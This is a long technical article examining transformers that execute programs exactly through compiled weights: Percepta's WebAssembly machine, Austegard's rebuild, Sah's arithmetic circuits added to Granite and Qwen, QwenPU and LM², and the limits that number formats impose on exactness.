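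The closest wrong addresses always score exactly 1 less than the right one. Under ordinary softmax with $\lambda = 1$, the right address would receive only about 56 percent of the weight if the head had written once to every nearby address. The scores grow with the square of the address, so at some address the number format can no longer represent a gap of 1.

### Reading the latest value

The quadratic key encodes the address of a write but not when the write happened. Suppose the stack slots in the 3 + 5 program are numbered from 1. The first instruction writes 3 to slot 1, the second writes 5 to slot 2, and the addition writes 8 to slot 1. The trace then contains two writes to slot 1 with identical keys. Hard-max attention averages tied positions, so `output` would read 5.5 instead of 8.

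He also says that the lookup returns the value "most recently stored" at an address, but the post does not explain how it breaks the tie. One solution is to add a small bonus for recency to the key. If $s$ is the position of the write in the trace and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, the key becomes $(2j, -j^2 + \varepsilon s)$ and the score becomes

$$i^2 - (i-j)^2 + \varepsilon s$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a read from slot 1 gives the 3 committed at token 5 a score of 1.05 and the 8 committed at token 15 a score of 1.15. The 5 in slot 2 scores only 0.10, so the read returns 8. The bonus must stay below 1 throughout the run, or a recent write to a neighbouring address could outscore the correct one. A trace of a million tokens therefore needs an $\varepsilon$ below one millionth, which requires much higher numerical precision.

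*llm provable computer*, another project with a searchable cache, keeps a separate history of writes for each address. Each write has the key (step, value), and the query (1, 0) gives it a score equal to its step number, so attention selects the newest write in a history. Something else has to choose the history for the right address.

*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical construction of a similar machine, using a "rightmost-match" read that returns the last matching entry. If a machine writes a value over several tokens, a read partway through could return an incomplete number. The construction avoids this by using only the reads from the end of the previous step, where every value is complete. Percepta's commit tokens mark a similar boundary, although Tzamos does not say whether they serve this purpose.

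The cache software could also delete an old entry when a new one arrives with the same key. That would work, but part of the machine's memory would then be in ordinary code outside the weights.

### Searching the cache with a convex hull

By the millionth token, a standard decoder has computed about 500 billion attention scores per head, because it compares every new query with every key in the KV cache.

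Percepta's decoder treats each key, which has two numbers, as a point on a flat surface. The convex hull of these points is the shape a rubber band would form if it were stretched around nails placed at every point. A query is a direction, and its best match is the point furthest in that direction. That point is always at a corner of the hull, so the decoder can ignore the points inside.

The software keeps the corners in order. In an address lookup, the scores along the upper side of the hull rise to a peak and then fall, so the software can find the peak by repeatedly discarding the part that cannot contain it. To read address 3 from addresses 0 to 4, it could first compare addresses 2 and 3, which score 8 and 9. The scores are still rising, so it discards addresses 0 to 2. It then compares addresses 3 and 4, which score 9 and 8, and returns the value at address 3. Searching a million keys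 takes about 20 such comparisons.

The rubber band doesn't fully explain this speed, because the keys $(2j, -j^2)$ all lie on a parabola, and every point on a parabola is a corner of its hull. A million different addresses therefore produce a million corners, and the hull discards none of them. The hull does remove outdated writes if keys have a recency bonus, since an older write to an address then lies directly below the newer one. Austegard calls the convex-hull description "slightly misleading" because different addresses are all corners, and attributes the speed to the single peak in the scores. His rebuild searched for that peak directly and was 35 times as fast as a full scan of 50,000 entries. He extrapolates that it would be 100 to 200 times as fast with a million entries.

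Tzamos describes the result as exponentially faster, which is correct for a single lookup, where the work falls from about $t$ to about $\log t$. Over a whole run, the work falls from about $t^2$ to about $t \log t$, which is a very large reduction for a long program but not an exponential one.

The method does not cover softmax attention, which most language models use. Softmax gives some weight to every key, including those inside the hull, and Tzamos says he does not know whether exact softmax can be made equally fast. He suggests finding the best $k$ keys in a series of nested hulls and applying softmax only to those, which would approximate the full softmax.

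The low number of dimensions is also a serious restriction. Tzamos says that hulls can handle keys with three numbers but become less efficient beyond that, whereas the heads of deployed language models commonly use 64 or 128. To use the fast search throughout, a developer would have to train a new model with two-dimensional heads. The post reports no such language model at scale and leaves open how capable one would be.

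The heads that compute running sums average every value, so the software can keep a total and update it with each new token instead of searching.

### What Percepta demonstrated

Tzamos reports that the machine emits more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary CPU. At five tokens per instruction, that is at least 6,000 instructions a second. Loom executes about 100 a second on its GPU, although the two instruction sets are too different for a close comparison.

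He also says that the machine runs "millions of steps in seconds", which overstates the speed. At 30,000 tokens a second, a million tokens take 33 seconds, and a million five-token instructions take nearly three minutes.

The most demanding program in the post is a Sudoku solver, which the machine ran on a famously difficult puzzle by Arto Inkala. It solved the puzzle in under three minutes, enough time for a trace of around five million tokens at the reported speed. This is good evidence that the machine can sustain a long run, but it doesn't show that every step was right, because a search program can sometimes make a mistake and still reach a valid grid.

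Tzamos also claims 100 percent accuracy on Sudoku benchmarks but does not give the number of puzzles. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, another demonstration used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, to solve a min-cost matching problem, which means pairing two sets of items at the lowest total cost. It also ran at over 30,000 tokens a second.

The post does not specify the number format, the processor, the memory size or which WebAssembly instructions the machine supports. It also reports no comparison between complete traces and a reference implementation, which would be the most direct test of exact execution.

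The post also does not report an experiment in which a general language model writes a program and this network runs it, so the combined system is a proposal. Tzamos writes that "the model" would produce the program for 3 + 5 and then switch to a fast decoding mode. But the 36-number network is not a conversational model, which is why Sah classifies it as a dedicated virtual machine.

### How Percepta made the weights

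In the post, Tzamos refers to the "compilation machinery" that his team built to generate the weights. But the sentence before that says the model "learns" its interpreter, which has misled some readers. For example, *Computation Beyond Tool Use*, an article by the software vendor Maxim AI, states that Percepta trained the transformer.

The code supports the second description. Percepta published it under the name transformer-vm, with an open-source licence, and its code page shows an update on 25 March 2026, two weeks after the post. The file list in *mlx-transformer-vm*, the outside port, makes the main stages fairly clear:

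1. A program describes the WebAssembly machine as a graph of simple operations.
2. An exact evaluator can run this graph without a transformer, and a separate reference interpreter runs WebAssembly in the ordinary way.
3. A scheduler assigns the operations to layers and allocates space for their results.
4. Another component calculates the weights analytically, which means from formulas.
5. The transformer runs with either a standard KV cache or the convex-hull version.

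The scheduler's file is called `milp.py`, after mixed-integer linear programming, a method for finding the best solution to a problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Sah also describes Percepta's weights as scheduled by this method. The scheduler probably solves the same problem as Tracr's layer assignment, with the added constraint that all the intermediate values must fit into a narrow residual stream.

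No component in the port's list trains a network. Percepta later published a second post, "Constructing an LLM-Computer". PulseAugur's *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights* describes its subject as turning traditional programs into weights. That summary is machine-written and very short, so it adds only a little support.

The case for compiled weights is therefore strong. The remaining doubt is whether the published code matches the version that solved the Sudoku, since Percepta released it after the demonstrations.

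The port also lists a "specialize" command among the features it does not yet reproduce. The command probably builds a particular program into the weights, so that the program no longer has to be supplied as tokens. Tzamos proposed this in the first post.

### Austegard's rebuild and its attempt at training

Austegard began without Percepta's code or weights. He and an AI coding agent wrote about 6,000 lines of Python in a day and a half, using a rented computer with no graphics card. The agent narrates the account of the work and says that neither of them has a background in machine-learning research.

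The rebuilt machine has the same width and head size as Percepta's, but a much smaller instruction set, with 12 opcodes for addition, subtraction, jumps, halting and rearranging the stack. It uses 964 compiled parameters and five of its 18 heads. To track the stack and the program counter, Austegard found it simpler and more efficient to look back at the previous position than to multiply an average by $t$.

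The test programs included Fibonacci numbers, multiplication by repeated addition, powers of two and parity. The trace matched a reference interpreter token for token on every program. This confirms that quadratic keys and compiled weights can run small programs with loops and branches. The tests did not cover Percepta's larger interpreter, and the account omits the number of programs and inputs tested.

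Austegard and the agent spent several phases trying to train a transformer to do the same job, after building the separate parts and before assembling the final machine. The account describes this as a mistake, because Percepta's claim was about compilation. The trained model learned the general structure of a trace, and its token predictions were 112 times better than chance. Its best result was 39 perfect traces out of 50, after the agent changed the training to start with easier examples.

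Breaking the instructions into smaller operations helped to locate the problem. The model retrieved both numbers from the stack perfectly but could not add them reliably. The account concludes that gradient descent was the obstacle, since the compiled version worked as soon as the agent returned to it. The comparison shows that this architecture can represent the right answer. But the training was a brief effort by non-specialists with very little computing power, so it is weak evidence of what a better-designed training run could achieve.

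Austegard has since expanded the project. *llm-as-computer*, published under his GitHub name, oaustegard, lists 55 opcodes modelled on WebAssembly's 32-bit integer instructions, along with function calls, byte-level memory access and a way to compile C programs. He reports 2.1 to 3.1 million steps a second in Python and 67 to 126 million in Mojo, a faster language.

Those speeds are hard to reconcile with running the full transformer at every step. Three million steps a second leaves a third of a microsecond per step, and a single matrix operation in Python usually takes longer than that. The benchmark probably uses a shortcut that produces the same trace without multiplying all the matrices. It is also unclear whether the transformer itself does the arithmetic. Austegard says that all operations are compiled into the weights, but also that the feed-forward layers "dispatch" opcodes, which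 could mean that they select an operation such as 32-bit division without calculating its result.

### What the guarantee depends on

Tzamos's guarantee that a correct Sudoku solver will run correctly depends on more than the solver. At least the following must also hold:

- The weights implement every WebAssembly instruction that the solver uses, including unusual cases such as overflow.
- The software that converts the compiled solver into input tokens does so without errors.
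- Every lookup returns the latest value at the right address, which requires a working tie-break and addresses small enough for the number format.
- The running sums stay accurate enough to identify whole numbers for the entire length of the trace.
- The convex-hull cache always returns the key that a full scan would have chosen.
- Decoding is greedy, and the trace finishes before the computer runs out of memory.

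These requirements are reasonable, and careful engineering could meet them all, but the guarantee in the post is incomplete without them. Two of them also concern software outside the transformer. For example, an error in the hull search could make the transformer read the wrong value even if its weights were perfect.

Successful runs cannot establish these conditions for every program. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) proves that for any finite set of tests, there is a model that passes them all and then fails on a longer run. The proof uses models that correctly look up their next step but have one extra attention head, which reads the earlier steps and pushes slightly towards a wrong answer. This push grows as the trace gets longer.

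Percepta's transformer also reads its earlier steps, so passing a million-token test does not rule out a failure at two million. But the theorem applies to someone who relies on test results alone. Percepta also knows how it constructed the weights, so it could prove that each lookup and each sum stays accurate up to a stated trace length and address range, and check the feed-forward circuits separately. Turkcan did part of this for Loom by proving that its subtraction circuit works at any width. Tzamos's post explains why the quadratic lookup should work but contains no such proof for the complete machine.

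## Adding exact circuits to pretrained language models

Percepta's network can run a Sudoku solver but cannot hold a conversation. Ordinary language models can, but they make mistakes in long calculations. Several people have tried to combine these abilities by adding compiled circuits to an existing language model, the host. The most detailed account is Sah's preprint of 20 November 2026, which describes the arithmetic circuits he added to IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B.

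### Obstacles in a modern language model

Compilers such as Tracr produce weights for a simplified transformer in which feed-forward layers can add constants, every position has a fixed address, and nothing rescales the residual stream. The models Sah worked with have none of these features.

These pretrained language models normalize the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward step, dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. A stored 7 therefore reaches the circuit as $7\lambda$, where $\lambda$ depends on everything else in the stream at that position. The circuit is not given $\lambda$, which varies more than 250-fold.

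The models also lack bias terms, the fixed numbers a layer can add to its inputs. A threshold test needs such a number. A circuit can store a 1 in the residual stream and build the threshold from that, but normalization rescales the 1 as well. Suppose the scale $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the circuit tests whether 9 is at least 5, using the pair of relu units from the simpler designs. The units return 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 instead of 1. Sah proves that no single feed-forward layer of the kind these models have can do this test at every scale, because its output shrinks towards zero along with $\lambda$.

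Lookups by position are also harder. Granite's attention uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. To read the token three places back, a head needs a score that peaks at that distance and nowhere else. However, many of Granite's rotations are very slow, and in a straightforward design the wrong distances still get at least 61 percent of the peak score.

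Finally, the residual stream has no empty space, because the host already uses all 2,560 of its entries. Sah tried to make room in Granite by removing some directions from the stream. Afterward, 97.5 percent of the arithmetic answers were correct, but the language model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 14.3 to 1,743.

Sah summarises two earlier hybrids that used training to repair this kind of damage or to connect the compiled network to the language model. Weng and colleagues (2024) compiled networks that follow symbolic rules and trained adapters to fuse them with a language model. Tracr-Injection (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) clears part of the residual stream for a compiled program, then trains the altered model to recover its language ability. Sah did not rerun either system, so his preprint provides no independent check on them.

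### Widening the stream and cancelling the scale

Sah avoids training by widening the residual stream, adding 1,140 entries in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. The circuit's weights use only the new entries, which the host's weights do not use.

The two parts still affect each other through normalization, which averages over the whole stream. The new entries are usually close to zero, so they lower the average and make the host's normalized values too large. Sah corrects this by multiplying the host's values by $\sqrt{2560/3700}$, or about 0.83, in Granite, and by the corresponding factor in Qwen. Without this correction, Granite lost 19 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and Qwen lost 54.

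To cancel $\lambda$, the circuit relies on a ratio. Normalization multiplies a stored value $x$ and a stored 1 by the same factor, so dividing one by the other recovers $x$. Transformers have no division operation, but their feed-forward units can multiply two numbers after passing one of them through the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(s) = s/(1+e^{-s})$, a smooth relative of relu. Sah adds up a row of such units, each with a different scale $\alpha_k$:

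$$x \approx \frac{12\Delta}{\pi^2}\sum_k \mathrm{SiLU}(-\alpha_k \lambda)\,(-\alpha_k \lambda x), \qquad \alpha_k = e^{k\Delta}$$

He uses $\Delta = 0.55$, so each scale is 1.73 times the one before. For a stored 7, the formula gives the following contributions, rounded to two decimals:

| Scale of the unit | Below 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 3.00 | 5.21 | 9.03 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
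| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 1.26 | 2.11 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 7.00 |
| $\lambda = 1.73$ | 0.34 | 0.56 | 1.26 | 2.11 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 7.00 |

When $\lambda$ grows by one step, every contribution moves one column to the left and the total stays the same. For values of $\lambda$ between two steps, the spacing of the units causes an error of less than 0.001 percent, before hardware rounding. But when the spacing was too coarse, at $\Delta = 1.35$, Granite's accuracy on 150 arithmetic problems fell from 100 to 30 percent.

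A threshold test then takes two layers. The first produces a number $p$ that is large if the value exceeds the threshold and almost zero otherwise. The second uses the same row of units to divide $p$ by itself, which gives 1 when $p$ is large. When $p$ is almost zero, it lies beyond the end of the row, where every unit contributes almost nothing, so the result is 0. In a separate comparison, Sah replaced the row with a single unit, and accuracy fell from 96.7 to 8.3 percent on Granite and from 99.7 to 20.0 percent on Qwen.

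### Moving values between tokens

Sah combines 64 rotation frequencies, some with positive weights and some with negative ones, to read from an exact distance in Granite. After scaling, the score is 1 at the right distance and −0.355 or lower at every other distance up to 1,024 tokens. Tokens with nothing to send have a key and a value of zero, so they score 0. If the target token has something to send, its score of 1 is the highest. Otherwise, the highest score is 0, and the reader receives zero instead of a stray value from another token.

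The sending token's $\lambda$ differs from the reader's, so the sending token sends its stored 1 along with its value. The reader again divides the value by the stored 1, which cancels the sending token's $\lambda$. Without this pairing, Granite got none of 150 test problems right.

Qwen needed another method because 24 of its 32 layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, which update a fixed-size memory with each token instead of looking up earlier tokens. These layers also contain a small filter that mixes each token with the three before it. Sah clears the memory at each step and uses only the filter, which can fetch a value from one to three tokens back. Several of these layers in succession reach nine tokens back. The circuit occupies 12 of the DeltaNet layers and leaves Qwen's eight attention layers unchanged.

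Qwen also uses the same table to read input tokens and to score output tokens. A mark that lets the circuit recognise an incoming 5 would therefore also raise the score for writing 5. Sah stores each mark twice and gives the copies opposite signs at the output, so they cancel unless the circuit changes one of them.

### Writing digits that the host can read

Granite's tokenizer splits numbers into pieces of one to three digits, and a number of up to six digits can appear in 51 patterns. The circuit recognises all of them, but Sah's first version wrote its answers one digit at a time. He tested this version on 60 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Granite's score fell from 41 to 22, even though the circuit computed the right numbers in 18 of the 19 newly failed problems.

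The host model had copied numbers incorrectly, turning 64 into 6.4 and 28 into 228. After the circuit correctly gave 1250 for 5 × 250, Granite generated text calling the answer wrong.

Sah traced this to how the digits were split into tokens. He gave the unmodified Granite the text of two failed problems with the digits split in the same unusual way, and it made the same mistakes, but it continued correctly with normal tokens. His final version groups digits in threes from the right, so that 1245 becomes 1 and 245, and Granite's score rose to 42 out of 60. Qwen never had this problem because its tokenizer always uses single digits.

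After the last digit, the circuit's contribution to the output scores drops to zero and the host model generates text alone. Sah tested this on 50 sentences with a calculation partway through. Granite resumed the sentence properly in 98 percent of cases and Qwen in all of them.

### Accuracy on six-digit arithmetic

The circuits accept whole numbers from −999,999 to 999,999, but they can multiply two numbers only if those numbers have at most seven digits in total. They can calculate 1234 × 567, for example, but not 1234 × 5678. "Six-digit arithmetic" therefore includes adding two six-digit numbers but not multiplying them. When a multiplication exceeds the limit, the circuit does not activate and the host model answers without it.

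Sah tested addition, subtraction and multiplication on 1,200 problems, 800 of them bare equations and 400 inside sentences. The results below are for BF16:

| What counts as correct | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified host: first whole number in its answer | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| With circuit: tokens that the circuit writes | 99.17% | 100% |
| With circuit: first whole number in the visible answer | 97.08% | 99.50% |
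| With circuit: visible answer with no decimals added | 90.75% | 99.50% |

The second row is the preprint's headline result, but the lower rows measure what a user sees. Most of the gap arises after the circuit stops and the host model resumes generating text. For the prompt `10+ -8=`, Qwen's circuit wrote the correct answer, 2, and stopped. Qwen then added a 0, so the visible answer was 20. Granite also tends to add decimals after a bare equation. On the strictest count, it scored 87.0 percent for bare equations and 98.25 percent for calculations inside sentences, where the surrounding words suggest a sensible continuation.

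In a broader test of 3,000 problems in eight layouts, the first-whole-number scores fell to 94.07 percent for Granite and 96.60 percent for Qwen. Two of the layouts were deliberately awkward. In `888+-25=`, for example, the tokenizer merges the plus and minus signs into one token that the circuit does not recognise.

As a baseline, Sah briefly fine-tuned both models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On the comparison problems, Granite's score rose from 24.7 to 42.2 percent, but Qwen's fell from 73.7 to 61.7 percent. The circuits scored 96.7 and 99.7 percent. Neither LoRA-trained model could continue a sentence properly after a calculation.

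The training run was short. It also made Qwen worse at the task it was being trained on, so the run may have used the wrong settings or damaged Qwen's existing method.

Sah also used his compiler to build a circuit that evaluates logical formulas with three terms, such as `True OR NOT False AND True`. He tested all 576 of these formulas in three prompt formats. Both models answered every prompt correctly, while the unmodified Granite got 13.31 percent right. This test is better evidence of exact execution than the arithmetic test because it covers every formula in the domain instead of a sample.

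### Effects on the host

Before testing whether the circuits had damaged the host models' other abilities, Sah chose the tests and the largest loss he would accept on each. The 14 comparisons, seven for each model, covered mathematics, science, logic, medical questions and long passages of code. All 14 stayed within the limits. Over 4,392 questions, Granite's accuracy went from 56.47 to 56.92 percent and Qwen's from 66.14 to 66.37 percent.

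Adding the circuits does, however, change some of the hosts' output. Sah compared 48-token continuations of 80 prompts before and after the addition. Granite produced the same text for 40 of them and Qwen for 62. Adding a circuit slightly changes the rounding in the host's own calculations, which can change which of two closely scored tokens it picks and therefore the text that follows. The benchmark scores suggest that the new text is about as good as the old, but the method does not suit uses that require the host's output to stay exactly the same.

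A circuit that switched on in the wrong place could also corrupt ordinary text. Sah tested 11,134 cases per model and found no false activations. The cases included excerpts from news, medical abstracts and code, as well as near misses such as decimals, dates, sums with three numbers and multiplications beyond the size limit. Of the total, 600 cases were for the logic circuit.

These 11,134 cases were not a random sample. If they had been, zero in 11,134 would put the true rate below roughly 1 in 3,700 with 95 percent confidence. Sah also revised the design in response to at least one failure, in which an earlier Granite circuit activated on all 50 prompts that had a dollar sign before only the first number. The result is good evidence that the trigger is very selective, but a deployed model would process millions of passages, including patterns that nobody thought to test.

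The extra width can make a model much larger. Each circuit has only a few million non-zero weights, but storing them in ordinary matrices means storing many zeros too. Granite grows from 3.66 to 7.23 billion parameters and Qwen from 4.21 to 10.22 billion, and the standard loading software needs still more padding. Sah wrote a runtime that handles the non-zero circuit weights separately. With it, Granite's memory use rises only from 6.83 to 7.89 GiB, but the model takes about a third longer to read a 2,048-token prompt.

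Adding a circuit to Google's Gemma 4 E4B was more difficult and required adapting the method to its architecture. Sah reports only the logic circuit and has not yet compiled the full arithmetic circuit into Gemma. The logic circuit scored 47.9 percent and activated wrongly in 30 of 60 cases when he placed it in the upper layers, which reuse keys and values from lower layers. Gemma also has extra normalization steps and a scaling factor in every layer, and the circuit scored 10.9 percent without the right corrections for these. With the corrections, and with the circuit confined to the first 19 layers, it answered all 64 test cases correctly.

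Sah, an independent researcher, ran all of these tests himself. He repeated some of them on Apple and Nvidia hardware, loading the finished weights without the compiler, and the circuits' own output was correct on at least 99.67 percent of 600 problems each time. This helps rule out errors specific to one machine. The preprint does not name any outside group that has reproduced the results.

### Qwenputer and QwenPU

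Sah's circuits each compute a fixed function. Divyansh Agrawal's Qwenputer (2026) instead adds a general-purpose processor, a 32-bit RISC-V design, in extra layers of the language model Qwen3.5-4B (Chawla and Dhiman, *LM²*, 2026). RISC-V is an open instruction set that physical chips also use, so existing compilers can translate C programs for it.

QwenPU, also by Agrawal, adds a vector unit, which applies one instruction to several numbers at once. This suits neural networks, which mostly multiply and add long rows of numbers. Agrawal used it to run stories260K, a tiny language model with 260,000 parameters that writes children's stories. The model runs as a C program on a processor inside the weights of a large language model.

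The arrangement is extremely slow because each host token advances the processor's work only slightly and usually produces no text. QwenPU needs about 53,000 host tokens for each stories260K token. A stories260K token averages 2.11 characters, so each character of the story takes about 25,000 host tokens.

The figure of 53,000 comes from Agrawal's own repository, and Chawla and Dhiman quote it without remeasuring it. They extended his compiler for their own system, which shows that other people can get it to work but does not confirm the processor's results.

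The software developer Simon Willison describes *nesformer*, a related machine inspired by Qwenputer. Drew Breunig built it by putting an emulator of the 6502 processor from the Nintendo Entertainment System into the weights of Qwen3.5-4B. It plays Super Mario Bros. very slowly. Breunig's success makes it more plausible that Qwenputer works as described, but he built a different processor and did not repeat Agrawal's tests.

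### LM²: compiling the story generator directly

Chawla and Dhiman compile a trained story generator directly into the host model, without using the processor. One pass through the added layers computes the entire prediction of the next character.

They had to design the generator around their host's number format, BF16, which represents every whole number exactly only up to 256. Each hidden neuron in the generator adds up whole numbers and tests whether the sum reaches a threshold. The circuit can measure how far the sum is above or below the threshold, whichever involves smaller numbers. If the sum's possible values span no more than 511, at least one of these measurements never exceeds 256.

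Every layer of the generator stays within that limit. A neuron in the first layer adds 24 table entries between −7 and 7, so its sum can vary by at most 336. In the next two layers, each weight is −1, 0 or 1, and no neuron has more than 500 non-zero weights.

Of the 24 inputs, 16 are the most recent characters. The other eight come from a memory that records which character followed each short context the last time it appeared. If the name Lily has already occurred in the story, the memory's entry for the three characters "Lil" can supply the "y". Different contexts sometimes share a storage slot and overwrite one another. In short training runs, the memory reduced the generator's prediction loss from 1.379 to 1.274 bits per character.

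To choose the next character, the circuit compares the scores of the two characters in each of the 2,016 possible pairs from its 64-character alphabet and selects the one that beats the other 63. It then sets a flag that makes the host's original layers contribute nothing. Since those layers have no effect while a story is in progress, a faster version skips them and writes 85 to 90 characters per second on an Nvidia L4 graphics card. An earlier build that ran every layer wrote about seven per second.

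| | QwenPU | LM² |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
| Weights in the story model | 260,000 | 5.7 million |
| Host tokens per character | About 25,000 | 1 |
| File size | 26.7 GB | 18.1 GB |
| Bits per character, lower is better | 0.894 | 1.145 |

The drop from 25,000 tokens to one does not make LM² 25,000 times faster, because each of its tokens involves far more computation. Chawla and Dhiman estimate that each QwenPU token carries out about six of its story model's operations, while each LM² token carries out about 1.26 million. LM² does more of this arithmetic per character, but in one pass. Chawla and Dhiman do not compare the two systems' running times, because Agrawal's published speed comes from a separate program that runs only the circuit layers.

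The file sizes are not directly comparable either, because LM² has a much smaller host. With Qwen3.5-4B as the host for both, LM² is about 56 GB, more than twice the size of QwenPU. Even the 18.1 GB version is much larger than its host, whose 0.8 billion parameters would take up about 1.6 GB at two bytes each.

### An exact copy of a weak writer

Bits per character measures how well a model predicts stories it has not seen. A score of 1.145 means Chawla and Dhiman's generator typically assigns the correct next character a probability of about 45 percent, compared with about 54 percent for stories260K, which scores 0.894. The generator does worse despite having about 22 times as many weights. The gap between the running systems may be smaller, because the 0.894 score is for the original 32-bit version of stories260K, while QwenPU runs a version compressed to 4 bits per weight.

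The merged model matched its integer reference in the tests, including after ordinary conversation, so compilation did not cause the weakness. In a demonstration, a user asked for a bedtime story about a dog. The host wrote an opening sentence introducing a dog named Barnaby, and the generator continued, "He wanted to find a new toy in his mouth". The integer reference produces the same sentence.

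Chawla and Dhiman suspect the restrictions that made exact compilation possible, such as whole-number thresholds and the 16-character window, but they did not test each one separately. Wider layers and longer training helped only a little once the generator had its memory. QwenPU does not need these restrictions, because its processor can run any network that fits into its memory, but it uses 25,000 tokens per character.

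A program outside the network gets the host's routing decision by prompting the host to answer whether the user wants a story, then comparing its scores for "yes" and "no". The 0.8B host routed 56 of 60 messages correctly. It wrongly sent the other four to the generator: the Eiffel Tower question, requests for a haiku and a limerick, and a question about a story the user had already read. The 4B host routed all 60 correctly.

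Sah's circuits activate on a fixed pattern of numbers and signs, so they do not depend on a learned decision by the host model. No such pattern identifies a request for a story, so LM² has to use a learned decision to activate its exact component.

Adding the generator had a small effect on the hosts' ordinary replies. The 0.8B host gave the same 32-token continuation as before for 15 of 16 prompts, and the 4B host did so for 11.

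Chawla and Dhiman ran all the tests of LM² themselves, and their paper reports no reproduction by anyone else. They offer the code and trained models on request, whereas anyone can download Agrawal's compiler.

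## How rounding and number formats limit exactness

Sah's Granite circuit made a few arithmetic mistakes in BF16 and none in FP32, and the difference came from rounding. Programs need exact values, but transformers normally run on floating-point numbers, which are approximate.

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that sets its size, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. BF16 has eight significant binary digits, so its numbers are 1 apart between 128 and 256, and 2 apart between 256 and 512. BF16 cannot represent 257, so the hardware stores 256 instead.

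### Leaving room for error

A circuit can still produce exact answers if its designer knows which values are valid. If the valid values are whole numbers and the correct result is 7, the circuit can round a calculated 7.3 to 7. This works as long as the error is less than half the distance between valid values, which is one half for whole numbers. If the calculation gave 7.6, the circuit would round it to 8 and pass the mistake to later steps that use the result.

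The circuit also has to make these corrections often. An error of 0.02 is harmless by itself, but 25 such errors in the same direction add up to one half. This is why the SUBLEQ machine and Loom clean up their tables on every pass.

Transformers have no rounding instruction, but relu units can provide one. The usual threshold pair lets small errors through, so with a threshold of 5, an input of 4.02 gives 0.02 instead of 0. A steeper pair removes the error:

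$$2\,\mathrm{relu}(z-4.25)-2\,\mathrm{relu}(z-4.75)$$

This pair of units gives exactly 0 for inputs up to 4.25 and exactly 1 from 4.75 upwards, so it tolerates errors of up to a quarter. Adding one such pair for each whole number from 1 to 255 produces a staircase that rounds any byte and uses 510 units. A steeper slope brings the tolerance closer to one half but magnifies errors that fall on the slope.

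### How much softmax leaks

Softmax gives some weight to wrong addresses, so a lookup mixes a little of their values into the result. Suppose each address holds a byte, from 0 to 255, and the right address scores 1 more than its two nearest neighbours, as it does with Percepta's quadratic keys. Let $\beta$ be the scale that multiplies the scores before softmax, written as $\lambda$ in the original softmax formula.

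Each neighbour then gets $e^{-\beta}$ times the weight of the right address, and its value differs from the right one by at most 255. The error from both neighbours is therefore at most about

$$2 \times 255 \times e^{-\beta} = 510\,e^{-\beta}$$

Addresses two places away trail by 4 instead of 1, so their contribution is negligible at these scales.

| Scale $\beta$ | Largest leak from the two neighbours | Does rounding remove it? |
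|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | No |
| 7 | 0.47 | Yes, barely |
| 10 | 0.02 | Yes |

The worst case occurs when the correct address holds 0 and both its neighbours hold 255. At $\beta = 5$ the lookup returns about 3.4, which rounds to 3 instead of 0. At $\beta = 10$ it returns 0.02, which rounds to 0.

A growing trace makes this harder, because old writes stay in the sequence and each one adds to the error. If the two neighbouring addresses have $n$ entries in total, the bound becomes $255\,n\,e^{-\beta}$. The required $\beta$ grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so a million entries would require $\beta$ to be just above 20.

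With a large enough scale, the leak becomes exactly zero. FP32 has no positive numbers below about $10^{-45}$, so the hardware rounds smaller weights to zero, which is called underflow. Sah uses underflow to keep his circuits inactive during ordinary text. He feeds the inactive SiLU units an input of about −307, far below the −104 at which FP32 returns exactly zero in the software he analyses. The guarantee of an exact zero does not cover software settings that replace the exponential function with a faster approximation.

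Underflow can also damage an ordinary language model. ALiBi is a method that lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) found in *When Attention Goes Blind* that its penalties cause underflow, which sets a large fraction of the attention weights to zero and leaves some heads unable to attend to part of their input.

### Addresses that outgrow the number format

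A larger $\beta$ does not help if rounding has already erased the gap between the scores. In a quadratic-key lookup, the right address $i$ scores $i^2$, only 1 more than its neighbours. The gap disappears when $i^2$ passes the largest number up to which the format contains every whole number:

| Format | Significant binary digits | Every whole number up to | Gap lost near address |
|---|---|---|---|
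| BF16 | 8 | 256 | 16 |
| FP32 | 24 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| 64-bit | 53 | About 9 quadrillion | 95 million |

For a read from address 17, the scores of addresses 16, 17 and 18 should be 288, 289 and 288. BF16 can't represent 289, so the hardware rounds it to 288 and all three tie. If those addresses hold 10, 20 and 60, hard-max attention returns their average, 30, instead of 20. A read from address 16 can fail too. The key for address 17 contains −289, which rounds to −288. This raises address 17's score from 255 to 256, the same as address 16's.

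FP32 has the same problem at address 4,097. WebAssembly allocates memory in pages of 65,536 bytes, so if every byte has its own address, an FP32 lookup covers only a sixteenth of one page.

A recency bonus, one possible way to select the latest write to an address, reduces the range of usable addresses much further. For a trace of about a million tokens, the format must represent steps of $2^{-20}$ on top of $i^2$. FP32 can do this only for scores up to 16, or address 4, and 64-bit numbers can do it up to about address 93,000. Keeping a separate history of writes for each address avoids this problem because the scores are then step numbers, and FP32 represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly.

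Neither Tzamos's post nor the description of Percepta's public repository specifies a number format. The Sudoku run's trace is perhaps five million tokens long, which suggests that FP32 would not be precise enough if any head uses trace positions as quadratic addresses. With 64-bit numbers, those addresses would work for about 95 million tokens, or 53 minutes at the reported speed. Percepta therefore probably uses 64-bit numbers or a key design that avoids the problem.

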